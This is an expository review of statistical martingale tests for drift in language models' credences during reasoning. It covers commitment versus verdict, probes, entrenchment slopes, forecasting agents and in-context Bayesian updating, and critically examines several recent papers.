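After choosing a statistical test, a researcher has to decide which of the model's probabilities to apply it to. Suppose a model is working on a maths problem and has narrowed the answer down to 12 or 18. She could track its credence in a fixed proposition, such as that the answer is 12, or its confidence in whichever answer currently leads, which might be 12 at first and 18 later. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) defines two more quantities. The commitment is the model's chance of being right if someone stops it now and takes its current answer, and the verdict is its chance of being right if it goes on reasoning to the end.

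Suppose the model starts with a credence of 0.6 in the answer 12 and 0.4 in the answer 18. Further reasoning will change these credences to 0.9 and 0.1 with probability 0.625, or to 0.1 and 0.9 with probability 0.375. Suppose also that the model is calibrated, always gives the answer in which it has the higher credence, and faces many problems like this one.

| Quantity | Before reasoning | If 12 leads afterwards | If 18 leads afterwards | Average afterwards |
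|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in 12 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Confidence in the leading answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Commitment | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Verdict | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The commitment and verdict here are averages over problems. Out of 1,000 problems, the model would get 600 right if stopped immediately and 900 right if allowed to finish. The martingale condition applies to the credence in 12, which stays at 0.6 on average. Confidence in the leading answer and the commitment both rise, as they should when reasoning is useful. The verdict stays at 0.9, but it would stay constant on average even if the reasoning were bad.

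### Why confidence should rise

After the reasoning, the model's confidence in the leading answer will be at least as high as its credence in 12. Its credence in 12 will average 0.6, so its confidence in the leading answer must average at least 0.6. If there is any chance that 18 will overtake 12, that average must exceed 0.6, because in those cases the model's credence in 18 will be higher than its credence in 12. Mathematically, the maximum is a convex function, and the average of a convex function is never less than its value at the average input.

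The same thing happens to the doctor with the imperfect test. She starts 0.70 confident that her patient is healthy. After the test she will be either 0.75 confident that he is ill or 0.875 confident that he is healthy. Her confidence in the likelier diagnosis will average 0.84, while her credence that he is ill will still average 0.30. If the test could only move that credence to 0.15 or 0.45, with equal probability, she would think he was probably healthy either way, and her confidence in the likelier diagnosis would still average 0.70. The test would then be no use to her if she only had to name the likelier diagnosis.

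*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents deciding whether to ask for help or keep working. Waiting for more evidence doesn't change an agent's expected belief, but it can lead to a better decision. The paper compares waiting to holding a stock option, which is worth something even if nobody can predict whether the stock will rise or fall.

So a model that becomes more confident by reasoning hasn't necessarily violated the martingale condition. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models are more confident in their chosen answers when they reason first, whether those answers are right or wrong, and that the increase is larger for wrong answers. Even the calibrated model in the table becomes more confident in the answers it gets wrong. After reasoning, it gives 100 wrong answers out of 1,000 with 90% confidence, whereas before it gave none with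 that much confidence. The paper also found that reasoning made most models less well calibrated. This is a real fault, but researchers can detect it only with the correct answers. By contrast, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason at length were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons, and that their calibration improved as the reasoning went on.

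The rise is even larger if a researcher picks the answer to track in hindsight. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They traced each model's confidence in its eventual answer back through its reasoning. In one example, confidence rose sharply as the model converged on 3 inches, although the correct answer was 2. A rise like this is also expected from a perfectly rational reasoner. In the case of 12 and 18, the eventual answer has an average credence of 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.525 at the start and 0.9 at the end. To test for drift, a researcher has to choose the proposition before the reasoning begins. She can choose the answer that leads at the start, as long as she keeps tracking it even if it loses the lead.

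Welch and colleagues have better evidence of a problem, though their test also requires the correct answers. After reasoning, the probabilities of the answer tokens were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They think this is because the reasoning has usually reached an answer by then, so the probabilities mostly measure whether the answer matches the text above it. The rate of agreement between separate runs remained a reliable guide to whether an answer was right.

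### A forecast that can't drift

Suppose a model is about to write its next paragraph. With probability 0.7 it will write one from which 90% of continuations end in the right answer, and with probability 0.3 one from which only 40% do. Its current probability of ending in the right answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The expected value of that probability after the paragraph is the same sum, so it is also 0.75.

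This is an example of the tower property. The forecast someone should make now is the average of the forecasts she would make with more information, weighted by their probabilities. The property holds for an exact forecast of any fixed outcome, provided that no information is lost and that the model continues under the same settings and token limit. An exact forecast of the verdict therefore satisfies the martingale condition automatically.

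The probability that a chain of reasoning will end in the right answer should be free of drift whether further thinking helps or hurts. If a model has the right answer now but will switch to a wrong one in a quarter of continuations, this probability is already 0.75. Researchers often train probes to predict whether a chain will end in the right answer, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a stable prediction is no evidence that the reasoning is harmless.

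The size of the changes in a forecast is still informative. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the tower property to calculate how much accuracy a forecaster loses by not waiting for the complete text. The expected increase in squared error equals the expected sum of the squared changes still to come. In the example, the next paragraph will change the verdict by +0.15 or −0.35, so waiting for it reduces the expected squared error by 0.7 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.35² = 0.0525.

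### The model's own distribution over final answers

The tower property also applies to the probability that a model will finish with the answer 12, whether or not 12 is correct. At any point in its reasoning, a model has some probability of ending with each possible answer, taken over all the continuations it might write. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) estimated these distributions by sampling new continuations from each token of a text. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for 16 open models on maths and science questions, with 16 continuations from every 16th token.

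They found chains in which the right answer was the most likely at first but not later, and others in which the model found the right answer only after it had started reasoning. The martingale condition holds in both cases. The probability of ending with 12 is the average of what that probability would be after each possible next token, weighted by the chance that the model samples that token. A model that ignored its own reasoning and picked an answer at random would also satisfy the condition. So if a researcher finds drift in this distribution, her estimates or her analysis must be wrong.

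Those estimates can be noisy. With 16 continuations, the standard error is 0.125 when the true probability is 0.5. If the true probabilities average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, this noise alone would produce a slope of about −0.16 in the regression of updates on priors. The noise also inflates the model's apparent confidence in the leading answer. If two answers are exactly tied, whichever is ahead in the sample will have about 60% of the 16 continuations on average. *Forking Fast* (2026) reduces the noise by pooling estimates from neighbouring tokens, since the distribution usually changes sharply at only a few places. Pooling makes the method about four times as efficient, and it finds those places just as accurately.

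### Asking now and asking later

The martingale condition becomes a real constraint when a researcher compares the answer a model gives now with the answers it gives after reasoning. To get the early answer, she cuts the reasoning short, inserts the marker that normally ends it, and asks for a conclusion, which *ESTAR* (2026) calls a forced early stop. To get the later answer, she lets the model finish. The model therefore computes the two answers from different prompts, the first containing the unfinished reasoning followed by the end marker and the second containing all of its reasoning.

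*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) uses separate symbols for the distribution of a model's answers averaged over all the reasoning it might write and the distribution of its answers when asked directly. Nothing about how a language model works guarantees that the two match. A model might give the answer 12 a probability of 0.6 when forced to answer at once, but reach 12 in only 30% of its full chains of reasoning.

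Such a mismatch on a single question isn't necessarily a fault. The researcher has to run hundreds of chains to measure the 30%, and someone who has done that much computing can predict even reasonable updates, as the computer that had already calculated the digit of π could. A pattern across questions is more serious. If a model's immediate credence in the first option on a list fell by an average of 0.10 after reasoning, anyone could predict the fall from the order of the options.

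### Drift and surprise in the commitment

Zhou and colleagues make a similar comparison between stopping now and finishing, but they score the answers as right or wrong, so their measurements need an answer key, though their theory uses the same mathematics as the label-free checks. They split each change in the commitment into its expected value, which is the drift, and the remainder, which they call the surprise. Suppose the commitment is 0.75, and will rise to 0.90 with probability 0.2 or fall to 0.60 with probability 0.8. Its expected next value is 0.66, so the drift is −0.09. The surprise is +0.24 if the commitment rises and −0.06 if it falls, and its probability-weighted average is zero.

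When a chain ends, the answer the model would give if stopped is the answer it has given. The commitment and the verdict are then equal, at 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. So the verdict at any earlier point is the expected final value of the commitment. This is the present commitment plus all the drift expected along the way, since the surprises average zero:

commitment − verdict = −(expected remaining drift)

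The left-hand side is also the accuracy gained by stopping now. With a verdict of 0.50, continuing is expected to lower accuracy by 25 percentage points if the commitment is 0.75, and to raise it by 25 points if the commitment is 0.25. The verdict alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to stop.

Drift in the commitment is not a sign of irrationality, because a model whose commitment never drifted would be no more accurate on average after thinking than before. This is the main way the commitment differs from a credence in a fixed proposition, which should already be higher if the reasoner expects it to rise.

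### Continuing from a correct answer

To measure the gap, Zhou and colleagues gave a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters competition maths problems from the MATH-500 set. Every 512 tokens, they copied the reasoning so far and forced an answer from the copy, while the original chain continued undisturbed. They found 379 chains with a correct forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens. They then generated four new continuations of each chain from the point of its first correct forced answer, regardless of how the original chain had ended.

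The model lost the correct answer in 3.6% of these continuations (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 5.2%). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept it. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original chain later reached a wrong final answer, 47.9% of the new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98.0% at the other points.

The model always produced the forced answer by taking the most likely token at each step, so the commitment at these points was exactly 1 and could only fall. The 3.6 points therefore measure how often the model abandons a correct answer. They leave out the wrong answers that further thinking would have corrected, so they don't measure the overall effect of continuing.

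Zhou and colleagues then tried to make the model abandon its answer. At 90 of the points, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning that reported an error and presented a specific wrong answer as correct. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, it was correct 32.2% of the time and matched the wrong suggestion 64.4% of the time. But when they let the model continue, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. The commitment had fallen to about 0.32 while the verdict remained at about 0.94, so the expected remaining drift was about +0.61.

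The tower property doesn't explain why the verdict held up, because it covers only text that the model generates itself. The researchers wrote this sentence, so it could have lowered the verdict by any amount. The result is evidence that the model was good at recovering from this kind of interruption.

The result also raises doubts about whether forced answers show what a model believes. In a second test, the inserted sentence said the current answer was wrong but didn't suggest another, and the forced answers that followed were still correct 91.7% of the time. This suggests the model was often repeating the last answer it had read rather than revising its belief. A drift test that measured the model's credence right after the misleading hint would find a large predictable recovery, but much of it might come from how the researcher asked.

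The forcing procedure also affects whether the model answers at all. When Zhou and colleagues ended the reasoning early in 160 cases without prompting for a final answer, the model gave no answer in 69% of them. In the rest, its answer and the forced one were either both correct or both incorrect 85.7% of the time. All the experiments used mathematical problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the results might differ for larger models or for questions without a checkable answer.

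### Chains that finish early

Researchers have often reported that accuracy falls when models reason for longer. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell in their data because correct chains tended to finish sooner, leaving a larger share of wrong ones still running. Suppose four chains are running, three with the right answer and one with a wrong one, so accuracy is 75%. If two of the correct chains finish, accuracy among those still running falls to 50%, though no answer has changed.

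They separated this effect from real changes in the answers by following the same chains over time. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points. Chains that were still reasoning improved by 8.5 points, but the average dropped by 16.8 because other chains finished and left the group. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 4.4 points, with a gain of 20.0 from the chains still reasoning and a loss of 24.4 from those that left. Most of the other models and settings they tried showed a similar pattern, though at the longest token budget the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

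The same effect can create false drift in a credence. Suppose a model's credence in 12 is 0.5 and is equally likely to move to 0.9 or 0.1. Suppose also that the model stops reasoning if it reaches 0.9. A researcher who looks only at chains that are still running will see the average fall from 0.5 to 0.1, although the expected credence across all chains is still 0.5. To avoid this, she has to include the final credence of every finished chain in the average.

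### Probes that forget

Although an exact verdict can't drift, an estimate of it can. Zhou and colleagues trained probes on two models' activations to predict whether each chain would end correctly, then trained a second network to predict changes in the probes' estimates. The second network did about as well as it did with probes trained on the commitment. On a scale where 0 is no better than predicting no change, it scored 0.25 for the verdict and 0.28 for the commitment in the smaller model, and 0.24 and 0.22 in the larger one.

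One possible reason is that a probe usually reads only the model's current activations, which may no longer contain information that was available earlier. Suppose the activations contain a clue that the chain will end correctly, and this clue is right 80% of the time. The probe then estimates 0.8. If the clue is missing from the next activations, the estimate returns to 0.5, and then goes to 1 or 0 when the chain ends. Each estimate is calibrated given the activations the probe reads at that point, yet anyone who saw the first estimate could predict the fall to 0.5. The traveller to Shangri-la has the same problem when she arrives and can no longer trust her memories.

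When Zhou and colleagues also gave the probes an average of the earlier activations, the estimates became somewhat less predictable, but much of the drift remained. They could not tell how much of it came from lost information and how much from errors in training the probes, and they don't claim that forgetting explains their result. A researcher who finds drift in a probe's readings therefore can't assume that the model's own credences are drifting.

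## Tests across the steps of a chain of reasoning

He et al. used the Martingale Score, the slope of updates against priors, to test written reasoning for drift. At each step of the reasoning, a judge model gave a credence in a proposition that stayed fixed for each question, such as that an event would happen by a certain date.

They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus, where people submit probabilities for future events, and Polymarket, where people bet on them. The opinions came from r/ChangeMyView. For paper review, the model read the abstract and the arguments between reviewers and authors. It acted as an area chair, who decides whether a conference accepts a paper.

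The models reasoned in two ways. In chain of thought, a model worked through the question step by step, with a blank line between steps. In debate, it argued against a copy of itself. Each model was tested separately with three system prompts, which are instructions given before the question. One was empty, one told the model to be critical of its prior opinion, and the "prior-conforming" one told it to argue only for its existing belief and never hint at the opposite view. There were 54 settings for each way of reasoning.

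### Slopes in the three domains

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought settings, so credences tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The results for debate were less consistent.

| Domain | Method | Average slope | Positive slopes | Slopes significantly different from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Chain of thought | 0.04 | 18 of 18 | 15 |
| Forecasting | Debate | −0.01 | 6 of 18 | 0 |
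| r/ChangeMyView | Chain of thought | 0.10 | 18 of 18 | 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | Debate | 0.07 | 17 of 18 | 4 |
| Paper review | Chain of thought | 0.06 | 15 of 18 | 17, of which 2 negative |
| Paper review | Debate | 0.14 | 18 of 18 | 11 |

For chain of thought, He and colleagues report average slopes of 0.037 in forecasting, 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 in paper review. The paper review figure matches the average of the slopes' absolute values. Three of those slopes are negative, and the average with signs kept is about 0.057.

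These slopes apply at each step, so their effects compound. One judge gave 24,921 scores on 3,834 questions, an average of 6.5 per question. If the drift is centred on 0.5, five updates with a slope of 0.037 would move a credence from 0.70 to 0.74, and five with a slope of 0.103 would move it to 0.83.

He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, their name for a positive slope. The forecasting results fit this conclusion, since no debate slope differed significantly from zero. But in paper review, the slope was higher under debate in 13 of 18 comparisons. A step in a debate may also contain more argument than a step in a chain of thought, so the two are hard to compare.

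DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had significantly lower slopes than the other models, which did not differ much from each other. Such training might reduce drift, but R1 was the only model in the study trained this way.

The prior-conforming prompt partly tested the score itself, since a model that obeys it should look entrenched. Models did look more entrenched in chain-of-thought forecasting, where the slopes averaged 0.062 with this prompt, 0.031 with no prompt and 0.018 with the critical one. In paper review, however, the average fell from 0.086 with no prompt to about zero with the prior-conforming one. The models may have argued for the same decision on nearly every paper, which would shift all the credences together and leave the slope unchanged. Whatever the cause, the score is not a dependable measure of one-sidedness, because it dropped to about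 zero when researchers told models to be one-sided.

### Whose credence did the judge report?

GPT-4o, the main judge, received the question and all the reasoning steps in one prompt and filled in a probability for each step. Its instructions were to give its own probability, as "an independent third-party observer", after reading that step and the ones before it. The scores are therefore the credences of a reader. A one-sided essay by Llama 4 can raise GPT-4o's score whether or not Llama 4's own credence has changed.

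A reader's drift still matters because people also read these arguments. But the reader may be partly at fault, since a reader could learn to discount one-sided arguments.

If the judge also rated longer arguments as more confident, moving its score 4% further from 0.5 with each step, the slope would be 0.04 even if the writer's credence never changed. This slope is slightly above the average for forecasting.

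Showing the judge the whole chain at once creates another problem. The instructions tell it to ignore later steps when it scores an early one, but the later steps are in front of it. Suppose that the true credences have a standard deviation of 0.25, and that each step changes them by an unpredictable amount with a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose also that the judge's score for each step already includes half of the next change. Scores will then be too high before a rise and too low before a fall, which is the reverse of what independent noise does. The slope becomes

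0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10² / (0.25² + 0.5² × 0.10²) ≈ 0.038

even though the true credences have no drift. If the judge's score included only a fifth of the next change, the slope would be about 0.025. A researcher could prevent this by giving the judge only the text written so far and scoring each step in a separate conversation.

He and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that judge bias explains their results, because different judges agreed. The scores of three other models had correlations of 0.75 to 0.78 with GPT-4o's, and those of two human evaluators had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, on 20 and 18 questions respectively. But most of that agreement could come from differences between questions, since it is easy to see that one argument favours "yes" and another favours "no". Two judges' scores would also correlate perfectly if one judge moved every score away from 0.5 by the same proportion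 and the other didn't. The human evaluators followed the same procedure as the models, so they could have made the same mistakes. Calculating the slope separately from each judge's scores would be more informative.

### Entrenchment or a cautious start

He and colleagues read a positive slope as a sign that a model favours its existing opinion whatever the evidence. But a positive slope in their chain-of-thought runs can't show that a model ignored new evidence, because it received none. The model had the question from the start, along with the reviews in paper review, and everything after that was its own reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only internal reasoning and leave the search for outside evidence to future work.

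The slope could instead come from openings that were too cautious. A model asked about an election might first describe the race as uncertain, then recall that one candidate has led every poll for months. Regular revisions of this kind would still be drift, but the reasoning would be correcting an overly cautious opening.

In the domains with known outcomes, He and colleagues found a small tendency for credences to move closer to the truth, though not under the prior-conforming prompt. They measured closeness by the distance between the credence and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. This measure rewards overconfidence. Suppose 70% of a set of claims are true and a model gives each a credence of 0.70. Its average distance from the truth is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it raises every credence to 0.80 for no reason, the average distance falls to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, so the model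 appears to have moved towards the truth even though it has become less well calibrated.

The Brier score doesn't have this defect. It is the average squared difference between the credence and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. In the same example it rises from 0.21 to 0.22. Comparing the Brier scores of the first and last credences in each chain would show whether the reasoning had corrected a cautious start or added false confidence.

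### The link with accuracy

He and colleagues compared the Brier score with the size of the slope across their settings, and report that settings with larger slopes made worse predictions. In chain-of-thought forecasting, the Brier score was slightly below 0.25 at a slope of zero and above 0.25 at a slope of 0.04. The relation remained when they controlled for domain, model, prompt and way of reasoning.

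The paper reports that the correlation holds "across all setups", and elsewhere that entrenchment goes with lower accuracy in both forecasting and paper review. But its limitations section says that the study does not demonstrate the correlation for paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are so noisy. So the evidence for the link comes only from forecasting.

They also use the absolute value of the slope, which treats negative and positive slopes as equally bad. Noise can then look like drift, because slopes of opposite sign no longer cancel out. In forecasting, the debate slopes average −0.01 and none is significant, but their absolute values average 0.027.

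We can work out how much accuracy a drift of this kind would cost by itself. Suppose a model's first credences are calibrated, average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.25. Its Brier score is then 0.25 − 0.25² ≈ 0.19. Now suppose each credence moves away from 0.5 by 4% and the model learns nothing in the process. Because the first credences were calibrated, the Brier score rises by the average squared size of the move:

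0.04² × 0.25² = 0.0001

Over ten steps, the distances from 0.5 grow by a factor of 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48, and the total cost is

0.48² × 0.25² ≈ 0.014

The Brier score would rise from about 0.19 to 0.20, still much better than 0.25. The actual increase would be slightly smaller, because some of these credences would go above 1 or below 0 and the model would have to cap them at those limits.

Drift reduces accuracy more if the first credences are already too extreme. Suppose that claims given 0.75 come true only 62.5% of the time, claims given 0.25 come true 37.5% of the time, and other credences are too extreme in the same proportion. The Brier score then starts at 0.25. One step of the same drift adds 0.0026 to it, and ten steps add 0.044. But if claims given 0.60 come true 65% of the time, ten steps would raise that credence to about 0.65 and make it more accurate.

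A slope of 0.04 doesn't by itself explain why a model forecasts no better than chance. More likely, the models began with poor credences and drift made some of them worse. Hard questions or weak arguments could also produce both a larger slope and a worse Brier score. He et al. describe the relation in forecasting as causal, but a correlation across settings doesn't establish causation, even with these controls. For instance, the prior-conforming prompt could make forecasts worse by suppressing useful counterarguments, regardless of its effect on the slope.

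### Agents that receive data

Akke and colleagues found the opposite pattern in more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their agents searched for the best option in large sets of measured results from chemistry and biology. In one task, the options were 159,129 measured variants of a protein, which differed in the amino acids at four sites. In each of ten rounds, the agent proposed ten variants and then received their measured values.

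A judge model read the agent's reasoning in each round and estimated, for each site, the probability that each amino acid belonged to the best variant. Akke and colleagues also inferred the agent's beliefs from its choices, since an agent that puts the same amino acid at a site in most of its proposals presumably favours it. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.76 across 13,484 passages of reasoning. This is some evidence that the judge was not just responding to emphatic language, although the judge could also read about the agent's plans there.

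Three prompts gave the agents different amounts of information. The first gave the full chemical names and properties, and the second replaced most names with labels such as "ligand 1" but kept the properties. The third disguised the same optimization problem, using options such as "Lamborghini" and "birch", so that knowledge of chemistry was no help.

After correction for noise in the readings, the slope was negative and the excess movement positive for all three prompts in every round. The agents revised their beliefs too much when results arrived, then partly reversed those revisions. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as they did later, on average.

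Overreaction explains this pattern better than mistaken priors do. The belief analysis covered only six datasets, each with one best answer. If the models began with strong and mistaken views about those six, they would have been right to change their minds a great deal, and an average over many other datasets might have shown no drift. But the pattern was the same in the disguised version, which gave the models little reason to start with strong views.

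Akke and colleagues also found that agents kept choosing candidates close to those already listed in the prompt. The agents explored more widely when the list was removed and they could learn about past results only through a statistical tool. This fits the idea that data in the prompt had too much influence, though it is evidence about the agents' choices rather than a second test of drift.

These results are compatible with the positive slopes in chain of thought. The agent in the biochemical study received measurements between one credence and the next, while a model reasoning in a chain of thought receives only its own text. A model could give too much weight to both kinds of input, so that its own arguments reinforce its first opinion and new data overturn it too easily.

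Whether models overreact to new information also seems to depend on the task. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning with rules that have exceptions (birds fly, but penguins don't). It compares how models revise their conclusions when new information supports their earlier view with how they do so when it conflicts. The bias towards the earlier view was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, with at least 9,000 labelled turns for each model. For most models, the bias was larger in tasks where exceptions and conflicting sources accumulated over several turns. This comparison uses more information than the slope does, because it accounts for the direction of the new evidence.

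### Longer reasoning budgets

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that longer reasoning can make a model overconfident. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, 47 trick questions on topics such as counting and logic. They used four versions of the prompt, which asked for no reasoning, two or three sentences of reasoning, a structured solution, and a full exploration with checks. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1.

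| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Full exploration | 73.9% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

Average confidence rose only from about 0.95 to 0.98 while accuracy rose by almost 28 percentage points, so the gap between them halved. The paper's subtitle suggests the opposite. Hiremath and Hiremath put more weight on a separate measure of calibration error, which was highest, at 0.104, after two or three sentences of reasoning.

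The paper's reported calibration error of 0.044 can't be right. To calculate calibration error, a researcher groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the sizes of the gaps. The result can't be smaller than the overall gap, which is 0.493 here, because averaging the sizes prevents gaps in opposite directions from cancelling. Also, only 42% of the 1,368 responses were usable, and Hiremath and Hiremath recognise that the model may have been more likely to give a usable response when it was confident.

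Even with correct figures, this would not be a martingale test, because it compared separate answers to different prompts and measured confidence in whichever answer the model chose. That confidence should rise if reasoning is useful.

The paper proposes a mechanism that could matter for drift. A model writes each word based on what it has already written, so an early guess may persist and shape everything that follows. But in the paper's own experiment, accuracy rose with the longest reasoning, so the model must have corrected some of its early mistakes.

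Locking in an early guess doesn't by itself violate the martingale condition. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.7 in A. In 70% of runs it begins by arguing for A and ends up certain of it, and in the other 30% it begins by arguing against A and ends up certain that A is false. Its average final credence is still 0.7. The average drifts only if the model argues for its leading answer more often than its credence warrants.

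A low sampling temperature could cause that. A temperature of 0.1 raises the odds between two possible next words to the tenth power, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become nearly 1 and 0. He and colleagues used this setting for five of their six models and ran the sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, at a temperature of 1. Its chain-of-thought slopes averaged 0.081, compared with 0.065 for all six models, so the temperature is probably not the main cause of their result. Running the same model at both settings would be a better test.

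### Forecasts when news arrives

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested how a model's forecast of a future event changes when it receives new evidence. They collected 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a later news item. A model first gave a forecast as of the day the question appeared, then another as of the day of the news, with the headline and a short extract in the prompt. They compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in Metaculus users' average forecast over the same period.

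The models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three had been trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and three were related models without that training. They matched the crowd on whether the forecast should rise, fall or stay the same in only 21% to 35% of cases, whereas picking one of the three at random would give about 33%. The R1-trained models did better than the others. When Yuan and colleagues asked the R1-trained models directly for the direction, the best matched the crowd 49% of the time. The two larger R1-trained models did worse when given all the news up to that date instead of only the latest item.

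Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models usually get the direction right but respond too weakly. The low agreement rates make the claim about direction hard to accept, and the claim about weak responses depends on how they measured the changes. The models gave whole numbers from 1 to 10, while any movement in the crowd's forecast counted as a change. If the crowd moved from 70% to 71% and a model stayed at 7, they counted it as a disagreement. They also rescaled the crowd's probabilities by a formula that turns certainty into 0.73, while the models' scores covered the full range from 0 to 1. Equal changes in the two forecasts were therefore measured as different sizes.

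The crowd is not a perfect standard either. Its members could read everything published that week, while the model saw one item chosen by a search program, so a smaller response from the model may be correct.

A model can move less than the crowd without violating the martingale condition. For example, a model that ignored all news and never changed its credence would satisfy the condition exactly. A researcher could use the same data to test the condition by checking whether the first forecast, or the topic of the question, predicts the direction of the later change.

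### Forecasting agents that record their beliefs

Some forecasting agents write down a probability as they work, so no judge is needed. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that searches the web for up to ten steps. After each step, it updates a record containing a probability, the evidence for and against, and open questions.

One question was whether WorldAtlas.com would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. It did not. The agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried the question five times and started from 0.5 each time. In one attempt, its forecast fell to 0.05 after the first search, because attempts to rename places usually fail. The forecast rose to 0.65 when the agent found that President Trump had ordered the change and that Google Maps had followed. It stayed there through several inconclusive searches, but the agent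 then submitted 0.28, with no new search result to cause the drop. According to Murphy, the agent had finally combined two pieces of information it already had, which suggested that the site used fixed images that somebody would have to edit by hand.

The squared changes in this attempt add up to 0.45² + 0.60² + 0.37² ≈ 0.70, although the agent's uncertainty fell by only about 0.05. Adding the final move from 0.28 to 0 brings the total movement to 0.78. This is well below 2.07, the level at which a single path from 0.5 becomes suspicious under Augenblick and Rabin's result. The drop from 0.65 to 0.28 isn't evidence of irrationality either, unless such late drops are common enough to predict.

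The starting value of 0.5 is a bigger obstacle to a test. It stands for having no information, so it may not be the model's credence. If most questions about possible changes resolve to "no", an agent that always starts at 0.5 will drift down on average. The Martingale Score would miss this drift in the first update, because the score is a slope and can't be estimated when every starting value is the same. The agent also keeps its submitted forecasts between 0.02 and 0.98, which adds a small false drift towards the middle at the last step.

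Murphy accepts that these updates may not be consistent with Bayesian reasoning, and compares them with a more explicit method. A model rated how typical each search result would be if the answer were "yes" and if it were "no", and a formula used the two ratings to update the odds. On 80 questions, the best version of this method had a Brier score of about 0.117, worse than the 0.088 for the agent's ordinary judgement. Using the form of Bayes' rule was not enough to produce good forecasts, because the ratings were only rough substitutes for real probabilities.

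Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained an agent partly on how well it justifies changes to its probabilities. The agent periodically writes a summary with its current probabilities and reasons, discards the rest of its notes and continues from the summary. During training, another model scored each stretch of work without access to the outcome and deducted points for changes that the evidence did not support. The trained agent had a Brier score of 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, compared with 0.205 for an agent based on GPT-5.5 and 0.134 for the human reference.

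They report that forecasts generally improved between an agent's first summary and its last, which is compatible with the martingale condition.

Chai and colleagues also checked 150 attempts by existing agents on 30 live questions for reasoning errors, including changes in probability without enough support. They found that attempts with such errors predicted the outcome correctly about as often as attempts without them, and concluded that outcomes can't reveal faulty reasoning. That would be a strong argument for label-free checks, but with only 30 questions, even a fairly large difference in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

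## Tests in which a model conditions on its own sampled answers

If a model's credences drift as it reads the news, it may have updated badly or expected different news. A researcher can rule out the second explanation by having the model generate the news. Falck, Wang and Holmes, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a drug trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have results. The company running the trial asks a language model to generate results for the other 50, one at a time, each based on all the results before it.

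The made-up results come from the model's own predictions, so they add no information about the drug. In a single run, the model's prediction for the next patient may rise after several made-up recoveries or fall after several failures, but over many runs these changes should cancel out. If the predictions rose on average, the model would have become more confident in the drug from its own predictions alone. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

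### Exchangeability and a weaker condition

In a drug trial, the order of the patients doesn't matter. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its items never changes its probability, so "recovered, recovered, ill" is as probable as "ill, recovered, recovered". Bruno de Finetti proved that a model with this property predicts like a Bayesian who thinks each patient recovers independently with the same unknown probability.

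A weaker condition is that the results are conditionally identically distributed, which means that every future result has the same distribution given the results so far. After 50 patients, for example, patient 51 is as likely to recover as patient 100. Exchangeable sequences meet this condition because swapping patients 51 and 100 can't change any probability.

The weaker condition is equivalent to the martingale condition. Let pₙ be the model's probability, after n results, that the next patient will recover. For the patient after that, the probability of recovery is the average of the values that pₙ₊₁ might take:

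P(patient n + 2 recovers | first n results) = E(pₙ₊₁ | first n results)

This holds automatically for any model that generates results one at a time. If the results are conditionally identically distributed, the left-hand side also equals pₙ, so the current prediction equals the expected next one, which is the martingale condition. Conversely, if the martingale condition holds after every possible history, applying it repeatedly shows that every later patient has a recovery probability of pₙ. The martingale condition does not hold automatically, because pₙ and pₙ₊₁ are predictions about different patients.

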